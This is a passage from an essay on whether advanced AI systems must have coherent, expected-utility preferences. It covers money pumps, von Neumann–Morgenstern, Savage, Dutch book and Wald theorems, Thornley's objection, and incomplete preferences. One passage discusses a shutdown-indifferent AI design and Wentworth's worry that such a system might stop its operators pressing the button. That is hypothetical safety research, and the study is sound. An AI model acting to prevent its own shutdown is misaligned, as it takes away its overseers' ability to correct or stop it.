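The last column of the table resembles the way economists measure inconsistency in shoppers. Suppose apples cost £1 and oranges £2 one week, and a shopper buys 2 apples and 4 oranges. The next week the prices are reversed, and she buys 4 apples and 2 oranges. She spends £10 each week, but each time she could have bought the other week's basket for £8. If she had swapped the baskets, she would have got the same fruit over the two weeks for £16 instead of £20.

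The economist Sydney Afriat's efficiency index gives this shopper a score of 0.8, as though she had thrown away a fifth of her budget. *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) describes it as the most common measure of how close people's choices are to perfect rationality. In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) measured inconsistency by how much money someone could extract from a shopper by exploiting her choices. They found many inconsistencies in records of households' food spending, but exploiting most of them would have yielded little money.

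Such small losses don't show that the shoppers were careful, because even someone who fills a basket at random can't lose much if prices hardly vary. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Relaxed Optimization*, therefore compare real choices with random ones made from the same budgets. They also measure inconsistency by how far a person's marginal trade-offs depart from the prices. They prove that a small departure wastes only a small share of the budget, though a large departure can also waste little. The 60/40 split fits this pattern because its marginal returns differ noticeably but its loss is tiny.

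A similar limit holds when an agent acts over many steps and cares only about where it ends up. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) considers an agent that sometimes steers towards outcome A and sometimes towards outcome B when both are within reach. If the agent always makes the best available choice, A and B must be equally good. If its outcome always scores within two points of the best available, the scores of A and B can differ by at most two points. An agent can therefore do very well while choosing inconsistently between outcomes of similar value, but not between outcomes of very different value. The argument doesn't require anyone to be trying to exploit the agent.

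These results weaken step 3 on the efficiency reading. Getting the most possible from a divisible resource requires equal marginal returns everywhere, which rules out wasteful inconsistency, but optimisation can be extremely strong without reaching that maximum. Suppose there are a thousand pairs of sites like those in the table, and each pair has its own budget of 100. Random splits would lose about 5.7% on average. A manager who splits every budget 60/40 loses only 0.5%, and the chance that random splits would do as well overall is less than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The manager therefore scores more than 1,000 bits on the measure from the previous section, while favouring one site in every pair for no reason.

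An agent that values resources linearly may still want to eliminate the last half per cent of waste, since half a per cent of 20 billion galaxies' worth of resources is 100 million galaxies' worth. But when returns diminish, halving a small error removes three quarters of the loss it causes, so even this agent has much more reason to correct large inconsistencies than small ones.

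## What do the theorems on expected utility add?

If the schoolteacher knows what each plan will bring, she needs only an exchange rate between marsh and clinics. Usually she doesn't know. A restored marsh may attract no birds, and a clinic may never get planning permission. The theorems on expected utility deal with choices like these. They prove something weaker than the claim writers on AI safety often cite them for, which is that an agent must either maximise expected utility or lose things it wants. The best argument of this kind is also the simplest, and it doesn't involve probabilities.

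### The money pump

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky imagines someone who prefers onion to pineapple on her pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. She is about to get a slice of mushroom pizza and pays a penny to have pineapple instead. The waiter then offers to swap the pineapple for onion, and then the onion for mushroom, both at no charge, and she accepts each time. She is back to mushroom and has one penny less. This is a *money pump*, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that together leave it worse off.

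Cycles like this can arise from reasonable tastes. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, so he prefers one lump to two and two to three. But he can taste the difference between one and three, and he has a sweet tooth, so he prefers three to one.

The pizza trick fails if the diner knows all the offers in advance. She would accept the last swap, so she knows that taking the onion would only lead back to mushroom. She therefore stops at pineapple, which she was happy to pay a penny for. Gustafsson avoids this problem by having the waiter ask for payment first. The diner has her mushroom slice, and the waiter says that for a penny he will go away and leave her with it. If she refuses, he will offer her onion, and if she refuses that, he will offer her pineapple.

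She works backwards from the last offer. If she reached it, she would swap mushroom for pineapple. Refusing onion when the waiter offers it would therefore leave her with pineapple, and she prefers onion, so she would take it. Her first choice is then between onion and mushroom less a penny. She prefers mushroom by more than a penny, so she pays a penny for the mushroom slice she already had. With many more rounds, the same reasoning leads an agent to pay over $1,000,000.

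Cyclic preferences can be wasteful even when nobody is trying to exploit them. Suppose a search keeps one plan at a time and replaces it whenever it finds one it prefers. If its preferences run in a cycle, it can go round the same three plans forever without looking at a fourth. An agent that searches through millions of plans would lose far more this way than to someone exploiting the cycle for pennies.

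Removing the cycle does not settle which topping is best. As Yudkowsky notes, the three toppings can be ranked without ties in six ways, and any of these rankings would save the penny.

### Four theorems

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem, from the 1940s, covers *lotteries*, which are options whose possible outcomes have known probabilities. They proved that an agent's preferences match the expected value of some utility function if and only if they meet four conditions, or axioms:

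- **Completeness:** of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them.
- **Transitivity:** if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.
- **Independence:** if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance *p* of X, and otherwise Z, to the same chance *p* of Y, and otherwise Z.
- **Continuity:** if the agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

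The theorem also gives the numbers a meaning. The schoolteacher's utilities were 10 for the clinic, 6 for the marsh and 0 for leaving the valley alone. The 6 means that she is indifferent between getting the marsh for sure and taking a gamble with a 60% chance of the clinic and a 40% chance of leaving the valley alone. If we doubled all three numbers, or added a million to each, they would describe the same preferences.

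Von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given, but the schoolteacher doesn't know the probability of a flood. In 1954, Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from an agent's choices. If she would rather bet on a flood than on a late frost for the same prize, she must think a flood is more likely. To turn many such comparisons into exact numbers, Savage needs axioms much like the four above, as well as her preferences over an enormous range of options, most of which she will never meet. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) describes this range as a rich choice domain.

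The *Dutch book* theorem concerns degrees of belief. A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money however things turn out. In Bruno de Finetti's version, as *Revealed Rationality* summarises it, an agent's probabilities are consistent if and only if nobody can make a Dutch book against the agent. In Yudkowsky's example, someone gives a coin a 60% chance of heads and a 70% chance of tails. She values an offer of 0.8 apples if it lands heads and 0.8 if it lands tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples. If the price is one apple, she accepts and is certain to lose a fifth of an apple. If her probabilities added up to only 0.9, she would refuse to give one apple for 1.1 apples paid whichever way the coin lands, because she would value them at 0.99.

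A gambler can use similar bets to make a sure profit from someone who breaks the other rules of probability. Suppose the schoolteacher puts the chance of heavy rain at 60%, and the chance of a flood if it rains heavily at 70%. She should then put the chance of both at 42%, but she says 20%. The gambler trades tickets with her, each of which pays $1 if it wins. He sells her ten tickets on heavy rain for $6. He also sells her ten on a flood for $7, which are cancelled and refunded if there is no heavy rain, and buys ten on both from her for $2. He makes $4 if there is no heavy rain and $1 if there is, with or without a flood.

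Abraham Wald's *complete class theorem* is about decision rules, such as "if the river is high in March, build the bank". Each action has a numerical loss in each possible state of the world. Suppose a flood bank has a loss for the schoolteacher of 0 if the coming years are wet and 10 if they are dry. Irrigation has the reverse losses, and a compromise has a loss of 6 either way. Tossing a coin between the bank and irrigation has an expected loss of 5 whatever the weather, so it dominates the compromise. Wald proved, under some technical conditions, that every undominated rule minimises expected loss for some assignment of probabilities to the states, or is at least very close to a rule that does.

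The mathematics is the same as in the example of the bitterns and clinic beds, with wet and dry years in place of the two goods and their probabilities in place of the weights. The coin toss provides the convexity. But the expected loss of 5 comes from averaging 0 and 10 using the coin's probabilities, and someone who dislikes gambling might prefer a certain loss of 6. Wald's theorem therefore assumes a numerical scale of loss and an agent that already judges a coin toss by its average loss on that scale. It then proves that the agent must treat the weather in the same way as the coin.

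### Thornley's objection

The standard argument that advanced AI will be coherent has three steps:

1. There are theorems showing that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximising expected utility.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not pursue dominated strategies.
3. So we will be able to represent these systems as maximising expected utility.

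In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Thornley argues that the first premise is false. He traces the premise to a 2007 paper by Omohundro, then goes through the theorems that people cite for it and argues that none of them has it as its conclusion.

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it derives | What it shows about losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Known probabilities and all four axioms | A utility function | Nothing |
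| Savage | Similar axioms over a very rich set of choices | A utility function and probabilities | Nothing |
| Dutch book | An agent that bets according to its degrees of belief | Degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability | Inconsistent beliefs can lead to a certain loss |
| Complete class | A numerical loss for every action in every state | Probabilities for the states | Rules that fit no probabilities are dominated |

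The first two theorems give no reason to satisfy their axioms. An agent that breaks an axiom doesn't maximise expected utility, but the theorems don't show that it loses anything. The Dutch book theorem does involve losses, but it constrains only an agent's beliefs, so an agent with perfect probabilities could still prefer onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom and mushroom to onion. Wald's theorem, which Yudkowsky calls "the real argument" for expected utility, comes closest to giving a reason, because it links avoiding dominated rules to expected utility. Thornley replies that the theorem assumes complete and transitive preferences from the start, because any agent that assigns a number to every loss must have them.

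Combining the theorems doesn't fill the gap either, because none of them derives completeness. Money pumps are the obvious way to fill it, and Gustafsson offers one for each axiom except continuity, for which he admits he has only something close to one. Someone violates continuity if she prefers two candy bars to one but would not accept any chance of sudden death, however tiny, for the second bar. An exploiter can charge her a fixed sum to remove a risk as small as he likes, but she gets something for her money because the risk was real.

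Money-pump arguments rely on debatable assumptions about how an agent chooses, so Thornley does not count them as theorems. He adds that Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume completeness. If an agent can safely do without completeness, as Thornley believes, those arguments fail.

This last point goes too far, because Gustafsson's arguments against cycles and for a weaker form of independence don't assume completeness. The weaker form says that an agent that prefers X to Y must not reverse its preference when someone adds the same chance of Z to both. The full axiom also requires the agent to keep its preference for X, and the argument for that part does need completeness. So the money pumps can show that certain conflicts between preferences are costly, even if they can't show that an agent must have a preference between every two options.

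### Is it only a quarrel about words?

Several readers objected to Thornley's title. One commenter uses "coherence theorem" loosely, for any proof that an agent following certain principles must have a certain property. By that standard, all four theorems qualify. The commenter compared Thornley to someone who says there are no impossibility theorems about voting, on the grounds that some voting systems don't meet the assumptions of Kenneth Arrow's theorem. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) uses "coherence theorem" in much the same way, for results that explain an agent's behaviour by a utility function if the agent satisfies some axioms.

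Thornley accepts loose uses of the term "coherence theorem", but points out that the three-step argument then fails. If a coherence theorem shows only what follows from the axioms, we need a separate reason to think that advanced AI systems will satisfy them. I think he is right about the argument, whatever one thinks of the title.

The commenter who made the comparison with voting also thought Thornley was attacking a position that nobody holds, since a very powerful AI could violate the axioms in some case that never matters. Thornley answered that he was targeting a much weaker claim, that every agent that doesn't maximise expected utility would pursue a dominated strategy in at least *some* situation. No theorem on his list establishes even this weaker claim.

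John Wentworth (johnswentworth), who wrote the toy theorem about outcomes A and B, gives a different reply. In a review quoted in *There are no coherence theorems*, he argues that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem is not the central one, because it takes probabilities as given. He puts more weight on the theorems of Savage and Wald, which derive them. But he is persuaded by how many different results point towards expected utility rather than by any single theorem, and he suspects that nobody has yet found the theorem that would explain why they do.

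Agreement among many results is good evidence when they start from different assumptions. These theorems mostly start from similar ones, since von Neumann and Morgenstern, Savage and Wald all assume complete preferences in some form. In 1962, Robert Aumann called completeness perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, in a passage that *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) quotes. Wentworth's reply therefore gives good support to the conditions that the theorems derive in different ways, such as consistent probabilities, but little to completeness, which they all assume.

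*On The Independence Axiom*, a LessWrong post from March 2026, points to agreement in the opposite direction. It lists several theories of choice that economists developed separately, all of which weaken or drop independence, and concludes that the axiom is too strong. This agreement is not decisive either, because cumulative prospect theory, for example, aims to describe how people actually choose, and people make mistakes.

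### A switch and a coin

Independence is the axiom that makes an agent multiply utilities by probabilities. The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to it. In Yudkowsky's version, most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million.

No utility function fits both preferences. Let nothing have a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1, and $5 million a utility of *v*. The first preference requires 1 > 0.9*v*, but the second requires 0.45*v* > 0.5, which is equivalent to 0.9*v* > 1. The second pair of gambles is the first pair preceded by a coin toss, where heads wins nothing and tails leads to the original choice.

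Suppose the schoolteacher has both preferences, and a showman offers her a game with a switch. The switch has two settings, "million" for the certain $1 million and "gamble" for the 90% chance of $5 million. He will toss a coin, and she gets whatever the switch is set to if it lands tails and nothing if it lands heads. The switch starts at "million". Before the toss, she pays a penny to move it to "gamble", because she prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. The coin lands tails, and she pays another penny to move the switch back, because she prefers the certain million. She has spent two pennies, and the switch is back where it started.

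She could avoid this by thinking ahead, because she would see that paying the first penny achieves nothing. Gustafsson has a version in which thinking ahead doesn't protect her. The switch now starts at "gamble". Before the toss, the showman offers to lock it there for a penny. If she refuses and the coin lands tails, he will let her move it to "million" for free.

She knows that after tails she would move the switch, so refusing the lock would give her a 50% chance of $1 million. Paying for the lock gives her a 45% chance of $5 million, so she pays. But she could have had the same 45% chance for free by refusing the lock and then leaving the switch alone. However the coin lands, she has a penny less than if she had done that.

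### Sticking to the plan

Edward McClennen's *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) defends agents that would leave the switch alone. A *resolute* agent looks at the whole game before it starts, picks the best plan and carries it out, even if it would choose differently at a later stage without the plan. A resolute schoolteacher refuses the lock and, when the coin lands tails, turns down the certain million, so she keeps her penny even though she still violates independence.

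*On The Independence Axiom* discusses this alongside a 1988 result by Peter Hammond. Hammond showed that independence follows if an agent carries out the plans it makes and if its choice at each stage depends only on what is still possible. A resolute agent meets the first condition but not the second. The post adds that agents who predict their own later choices and plan around them are also safe from money pumps. That is true in the game with two pennies, but the schoolteacher plans in this way and still pays for the lock.

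The diner can escape in the same way, by deciding at the start to keep her mushroom slice and refusing every offer. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes this objection to the standard pump, which works only if the agent treats each choice as the last.

Gustafsson distinguishes six forms of resolute choice and rejects them all. If the schoolteacher prefers the million after tails but turns it down, she acts against everything she cares about at that moment, which he considers irrational. If making the plan changed her preferences so that she now wants the gamble, she avoided the problem only by giving up the preferences that caused it. If making the plan took away her ability to move the switch, the plan acted as a free lock, which was not part of the game. She might also care about keeping to plans for its own sake. He replies that the reason for the plan has gone by then,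 and that being moved by the plan anyway is like finishing a bad meal because one has paid for it.

These objections are serious if the question is what rationality requires, but step 3 is about whether an agent needs coherent preferences to use its resources well. Even if a machine that carries out its plan and turns down the million is irrational in Gustafsson's sense, it has wasted nothing. Thornley draws a similar distinction between what an agent ought to do and what an advanced AI will do. Resolute choice is therefore a good reply if the question is about efficiency, and avoiding waste doesn't strictly require independence.

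Resolute choice does make planning harder. After tails, the schoolteacher can't choose between the million and the gamble just by comparing them, because the right choice depends on what heads would have paid. If heads had also paid $1 million, she might well have planned to take the certain million on tails. An agent running a large economy faces thousands of such choices every day. If it satisfies independence, it can leave each one to a subordinate who doesn't know what would have happened had chance gone differently. Otherwise, someone has to work out all the choices together as a single plan. This gives a strong optimiser a practical reason to satisfy independence, though an agent with enough computing power could ignore it.

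### Waste that anyone can see

Yudkowsky also makes a case for coherence that doesn't depend on a theorem covering every possible agent. *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*, an article on Arbital, a website that explains subjects such as AI alignment, describes someone who pays $50 for a taxi from Berkeley to San Francisco, $50 to go on to San Jose, and $50 to return to Berkeley. She doesn't need to have heard of transitivity to notice that she has spent $150 to end up where she started. If an AI system did this, it might correct itself, its programmers might correct it, or its training might reward it for wasting less. Such pressure, if strong and general, should remove any waste that is easy to detect.

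The conclusion is about how such agents will look to humans, since no real agent has enough computing power to be perfectly coherent. An AI might give a difficult theorem a low probability, then give a higher one to the theorem together with a helpful lemma, because it could see from the lemma how the proof might go. That breaks the rules of probability, since two claims can't be more likely to both be true than either is alone. But if humans can predict a large inconsistency that wastes an agent's resources, a more capable agent should also be able to find it and remove it.

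Arbital lists several ways in which this could fail. Some inconsistencies may do the agent no harm, so nothing would push it to remove them. People might also build a powerful system by running fixed methods on a huge amount of hardware and then prevent it from improving itself. And there may be an undiscovered way of making decisions that is better than expected utility.

Correcting an inconsistency also uses resources. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites an argument by Adam Bales that behaving as an expected-utility maximiser can have considerable downsides and only limited benefits. Yudkowsky's argument is consistent with this, since it applies only to waste that takes few resources to remove. It also gives an agent no reason to change if the agent already avoids the waste in another way, as the resolute schoolteacher does.

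On the efficiency reading, these results support the part of step 3 that rules out conflicts that waste resources. An agent that optimises strongly has good reason to avoid cyclic preferences, to keep its probabilities consistent, and either to satisfy independence or to stick to its plans. The results do not show that it needs a preference between every two options, which is necessary for a single utility function to represent it. On the target reading, they give no support, because all six orders of the pizza toppings are equally coherent and at most one is what the diner really wants.

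## Can a system use resources efficiently without a single utility function?

The schoolteacher may have no view on whether a restored marsh is better or worse than a clinic. If so, her preferences are incomplete, and no single utility function represents them. If she can still run the valley without waste, she is a counterexample to step 3 on the efficiency reading. A market may be another, since the many people in it have different aims and nobody ranks outcomes for all of them.

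Having no preference between two options is different from being indifferent between them. Suppose she has no preference between a clinic and a 300-hectare marsh. If she were indifferent, any change in the marsh's size would give her a preference, so she would prefer the clinic to a 290-hectare marsh. But she may still have no preference between the clinic and the smaller marsh, even though she prefers 300 hectares to 290. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. We can't treat the gap as a tie, because a utility function would then have to give both marshes the same number as the clinic while giving the larger marsh a higher number than the smaller one.

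Gaps like this seem ordinary. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in a psychology journal, rejects completeness both as a standard of rationality and as a description of how people think. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) conclude that cases like the two marshes need not be an obstacle to rational choice. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) found incompleteness and cycles together in its data on people's choices, so real people's gaps may come with worse faults. But someone can have gaps without cycles, and only a person like that is a serious counterexample.

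### A loss that nobody forces

Suppose the schoolteacher has the 300-hectare marsh, and a developer offers her the clinic in exchange. She has no preference against the exchange, so she may accept. He then offers her the 290-hectare marsh for the clinic. She has no preference against that either, and if she accepts, she ends up with a marsh ten hectares smaller than the one she started with. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested this trap in 1997. Gustafsson, in *Money-Pump Arguments*, considers the case for completeness compelling.

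Unlike the diner with cyclic tastes, the schoolteacher could refuse either exchange without acting against any preference. Thornley therefore proposes that agents with preference gaps follow a rule of never taking an option worse than one they have already turned down. When the schoolteacher accepts the clinic, she turns down the 300-hectare marsh, so under the rule she must refuse the 290-hectare marsh. She therefore keeps the clinic and has lost nothing by her own standards.

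The rule would be a poor one if it sometimes made her choose something she liked less. Thornley shows that it never does, provided her preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can work backwards from her later choices. Suppose she has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The rule makes her act against her preferences only if it excludes Y, because Y is worse than X, and leaves her with Z, which is worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z is also worse than X, so she would have foreseen this and taken X.

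In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) developed the idea into a set of theorems. His agent compares whole plans. It rules out any plan that is worse than another available plan or one it could have chosen earlier, and picks freely from the rest. Its preferences don't have to be transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

Petersen calls an agent *unexploitable* if its preferences never compel it to accept a sure loss, and *opportunistic* if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even by an arbitrary choice. When outcomes are certain, an agent with these preferences is unexploitable even if it never looks ahead. To be opportunistic, it has to plan and remember what it could have had. Petersen proves that planning by working backwards isn't always enough without this memory, but that an agent that does both is opportunistic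 under certainty and uncertainty.

So an agent can avoid every dominated plan while having no preference between the marsh and the clinic. This refutes the strictest version of step 3, that avoiding waste requires a complete ranking.

### Does the rule close the gaps?

After the schoolteacher has chosen the clinic over the larger marsh, she will refuse the smaller marsh whenever the developer offers it, so she now acts as if she preferred the clinic. If each choice adds a constraint like this, an agent that makes enough choices might end up acting as if it had a complete ranking. Petersen calls this worry *trammelling*.

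He answers with a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, we can predict that it will eat, but it was equally free to go to the water, so its choice doesn't show that it preferred hay to water. Observing more choices may not help much. *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?* (Cajueiro and Ribeiro, 2025) shows that testing whether choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard.

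Petersen also considers agents that, unlike the mule, come to face choices they had never thought of. If the new choices involve only familiar options, the rule closes no gaps. If new options appear, some gaps may close, but not all. Suppose the schoolteacher can rank any two marshes, any two clinics and any two schools, but can't compare options of different kinds. However many choices she faces, she can still choose arbitrarily among at least three options, one of each kind.

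Wentworth was not satisfied because, on his reading, the agent picks a plan at the beginning and then behaves as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so all the trammelling happens at once. Thornley was studying gaps in order to design an AI system that has no preference about whether people press its shutdown button. Wentworth feared that if the system picked a plan in which nobody presses the button, it would then stop its operators from pressing it.

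Wentworth's objection is serious for that design, but it does less to defend step 3. The agent didn't need a ranking to choose its plan well, but its later choices need to be consistent with each other, as they would be if it had one.

### Gambles with gaps

Petersen's results on uncertainty assume that the agent evaluates gambles sensibly, and gaps in its preferences make this harder. Suppose an official has two envelopes, one of them red. He tosses a coin to decide which will contain the deed to the marsh and which the contract for the clinic, then adds £100 to the red one. The schoolteacher can have either envelope but doesn't know how the coin landed.

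The red envelope seems better because it offers the same even chance of the marsh or the clinic, with £100 added. But if it contains the marsh, the blue envelope contains the clinic, and £100 is too little to make her prefer the marsh. The same is true if the two are swapped. So the blue envelope is certain not to contain something she likes less than what is in the red one.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue that she should still prefer the red envelope, because it gives her the same chances of better outcomes. Resource efficiency supports their conclusion, because if she faced this choice a thousand times and always took the blue envelope, she would end up with about as many marshes and clinics as if she had always taken the red one, but £100,000 less.

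She can avoid this loss by using several utility functions. Nau (2006), in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, showed that if we drop completeness from a standard set of axioms, we get a set of expected utilities instead of just one. Roughly, the agent prefers one gamble to another when it has higher expected utility under every function in the set. One function might rank the clinic above both marshes and another might rank it below both, so she has no preference between marsh and clinic. But an extra £100 has positive value under every function, so she prefers the red envelope.

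### Committees and markets

Wentworth (2019), in *Why Subagents?*, treats such a set of utility functions as a committee in which every member has a veto. In the valley, a birdwatcher ranks the 300-hectare marsh first, the 290-hectare marsh second and the clinic last. A doctor ranks the clinic first and then the two marshes in the same order. Both will agree to replace the smaller marsh with the larger, but the birdwatcher will veto replacing either marsh with the clinic, and the doctor will veto the reverse. Wentworth argues that such a committee can represent any cycle-free preferences over a finite number of options. When its preferences have a gap, the committee keeps what it already has, whereas the mule chooses arbitrarily.

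His main example is a financial market. In an idealised market, trading leads to a Pareto-efficient outcome, where no trader can be made better off without making another worse off. Yet the market need not have a *representative agent*, which in Wentworth's sense is a single utility maximiser whose choices would match those of the whole market. This is because the market's choices depend on how wealth is distributed among the traders as well as on their total assets.

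Suppose a market contains 100 sacks of barley and 100 barrels of fish. Ada's utility is her fish times the square of her barley, and Ben's is his barley times the square of his fish. An outside merchant offers 10 sacks of barley for 10 barrels of fish. If Ada owns nearly everything, she accepts, because her utility rises from 1,000,000 to 110² × 90 = 1,089,000. If Ben owns nearly everything, he refuses, because his utility would fall from 1,000,000 to 110 × 90² = 891,000. To match both decisions, a utility function over the market's total goods would have to rank 110 sacks and 90 barrels both above and below 100 of each.

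Nate Soares of MIRI replied that total goods are the wrong outcomes to rank. Barley for Ada and barley for Ben are different outcomes, so a market could have coherent preferences about who owns what. This explains why the merchant gets different answers. But the ranking is still incomplete, because the market has no preference between different divisions of wealth between Ada and Ben when each will veto any transfer of their own wealth to the other.

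### What vetoes forgo

Soares's main objection was that vetoes make people miss gains they could have secured. Suppose a committee has two members, A and B, and expects one of two offers with equal probability. One offer would give A 3 points and take 1 from B, and the other would do the reverse. If the members vote when the offer arrives, whoever stands to lose will veto it, so both get 0. If they agree beforehand to accept either offer, each can expect 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × (−1) = 1 point.

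A single agent that maximised the sum of their points would also accept both offers, since each adds 2 in total. Any agent that gave one member between one third and three times the weight of the other would too.

The weights matter more when the odds are uneven. If the first offer has an 80% chance of arriving, accepting both would gain the first member 2.2 points on average but lose the second 0.2. They could agree to accept the second offer always and the first only if a coin lands heads. The first member then expects 0.8 × 0.5 × 3 − 0.2 = 1, and the second expects −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2. An agent that gave the second member three times the weight could not do better than this policy, because the first offer would be worth 3 − 3 = 0 to it. If the members can randomise between policies, every efficient agreement maximises some weighted sum of their expected points. This follows from convexity,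 as did the schoolteacher's common rate for bitterns and clinic beds.

Soares persuaded Wentworth to retract his earlier claim. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and Lorell (2023) describe two friends who have to share a pizza, but their argument also applies to the birdwatcher and the doctor. Suppose the pair run many valleys and expect 40 chances to exchange a 290-hectare marsh for a clinic, and 60 chances to exchange a clinic for a 300-hectare marsh. At present they veto all these exchanges. They could instead agree that the birdwatcher will allow all 40 exchanges of the first kind and the doctor will allow two thirds of the second kind, chosen by lot. On average, they would then have as many clinics as before, and 40 of their marshes would be ten hectares larger, which both of them prefer.

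Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with gaps of this kind has an incentive to keep completing its preferences until it becomes a utility maximiser. They apply this to markets, which some economists say have no representative agent. If those economists are right, Wentworth and Lorell argue, traders are missing gains, and someone could earn a share of them by arranging the contracts.

### Why the members may not agree

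Members may have reason to keep their vetoes because negotiating uses up some of the gain from an agreement. With even odds, each member gains only 1 point, so they should keep their vetoes if negotiating would take more than that from each. They may also disagree about how to divide the gains. When the first offer has an 80% chance, both members gain if they accept it with any probability between one twelfth and three quarters. The first member wants this probability to be high and the second wants it to be low, and they could use up the whole gain arguing about it.

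Private information makes this worse. With even odds again, suppose only the second member knows how much the first offer would hurt her. If she would lose 4 points from it, accepting both offers would leave her half a point worse off on average, and she would need compensation. So she has a reason to say 4 even if she would lose only 1. If the first member suspects this and refuses to compensate her, they may both end up with nothing. They may also disagree about the odds. If each thinks the other's favourite offer has an 80% chance, neither will agree to accept both. Wentworth and Lorell recognise the problem and suggest that bets or insurance might solve it.

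The members must also keep their agreement after they learn which offer has arrived, when one of them would do better to use the veto. Traders can rely on courts and contracts, and a machine might be able to rewrite its own decision procedure, but an informal committee may be able to do neither. Soares accepts that many existing systems are bad at securing such gains, but his claim is about very capable agents, which he expects to find a way to secure them.

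*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a formal reason to doubt that merging always helps every member. In its model, each agent is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, and it values an outcome more the more probable it considers that outcome. If the agents merge by averaging their probabilities, which amounts to drawing lots for who decides, they can't all gain. If they merge by taking a weighted product of their probabilities, they can all gain, but only if there are at least three outcomes. The model concerns probabilities and not goods, so it doesn't contradict the example of the two offers, but it does show that the benefits of merging depend on how the members merge.

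In a reply to Wentworth and Lorell, Thornley concedes that the vetoes are wasteful but denies that gaps cause the waste. The veto rule makes an agent refuse anything that any of its utility functions ranks below what it already has. An agent with gaps can follow a better rule. If the schoolteacher has the 290-hectare marsh and knows that she can exchange it for the clinic and then the clinic for the 300-hectare marsh, she should make both exchanges, and she doesn't have to decide whether the clinic is better than either marsh to do so.

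If she doesn't know that the second exchange is coming, she may keep the smaller marsh and miss the gain. But then she won't know she missed anything, so she has no reason to change her preferences. Wentworth and Lorell admit that their members are oddly inconsistent, because they ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign contracts. They suggest that this fits a short-sighted agent whose preferences come from a far-sighted designer or from training. Their argument is strongest in that case, since a designer who can't teach an agent to look ahead may do well to give it a fixed ranking.

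A complete ranking of the options doesn't always help. Thornley considers two equally likely situations. In one, an agent that chooses the clinic can later exchange it for a better marsh, and in the other, an agent that chooses the marsh can later exchange it for a better clinic. An agent that can't foresee which exchange will be available misses the improved option half the time, whether it always chooses the marsh, always chooses the clinic or tosses a coin.

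The two members who agreed to accept whichever offer came don't need a complete ranking either. They never had to say which offer was better, because their plan settles only what they will do in the situations it covers.

### How much can an incomplete agent optimise?

Efficiency restricts what an agent can do where its preferences have gaps. Suppose the schoolteacher would always give up one clinic bed for more than three pairs of bitterns, or one pair for more than three beds, but has no view about rates in between. In one valley she gives up two pairs for one bed, and in another she gives up two beds for one pair. Each exchange is acceptable by itself, but together they leave her with one fewer pair and one fewer bed.

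She can prevent this by choosing one plan for all her valleys. If she can divide her resources finely and cares about the totals, a plan that wastes nothing will use the same marginal rate in every valley. That rate can be anything from three pairs per bed to three beds per pair, and she can pick it at random. So she needs a common rate to act on, but she doesn't have to prefer it to the others in her range. This is a weaker requirement than having a utility function, but it leads to much the same behaviour in an agent with vast resources.

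Planning is also possible in practice when preferences are incomplete. *Sequential Decision Making in Stochastic Games with Incomplete Preferences over Temporal Objectives* (2025) studies how to compute strategies for games of chance between two opponents whose preferences may be incomplete. A single number for each outcome can't represent such preferences, so researchers in this field use several.

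Gaps in an agent's preferences weaken the search for the best plan, because they leave more plans that no other plan beats. Karni and Vierø (2022), in *Comparative Incompleteness*, introduced measures of how incomplete an agent's preferences are and applied them to a choice of investments. *Ever since Ellsberg* explains that greater incompleteness enlarges the set of undominated investments in this kind of problem.

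The effect can be large. Suppose the schoolteacher compares a million random plans by several unrelated standards, and prefers one plan to another only if it does better on all of them. A plan is undominated if she prefers no other plan to it. With two standards, she can rank the plans from best to worst on the first. The tenth plan is then undominated only if it is the best of the first ten on the second standard, which has a chance of 1/10. In general, the nth plan has a chance of 1/n, so the average number of undominated plans is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1,000,000, or about 14. The table converts the share of plans that remain into bits.

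| Unrelated standards | Undominated plans out of a million | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 19.9 |
| 2 | 14 | 16.1 |
| 3 | 104 | 13.2 |
| 10 | about 103,000 | 3.3 |

An agent with two or three standards can still optimise strongly by ruling out dominated plans, since only a tiny share of the plans remain. With ten standards, about one plan in ten remains, and some of these may be close to the worst on nine of the ten. These figures exaggerate the problem for most agents because real standards often overlap. For example, a plan that wastes less money can do better on all of them. But an agent with many separate aims and no view about how to weigh them can't optimise strongly just by ruling out dominated plans.

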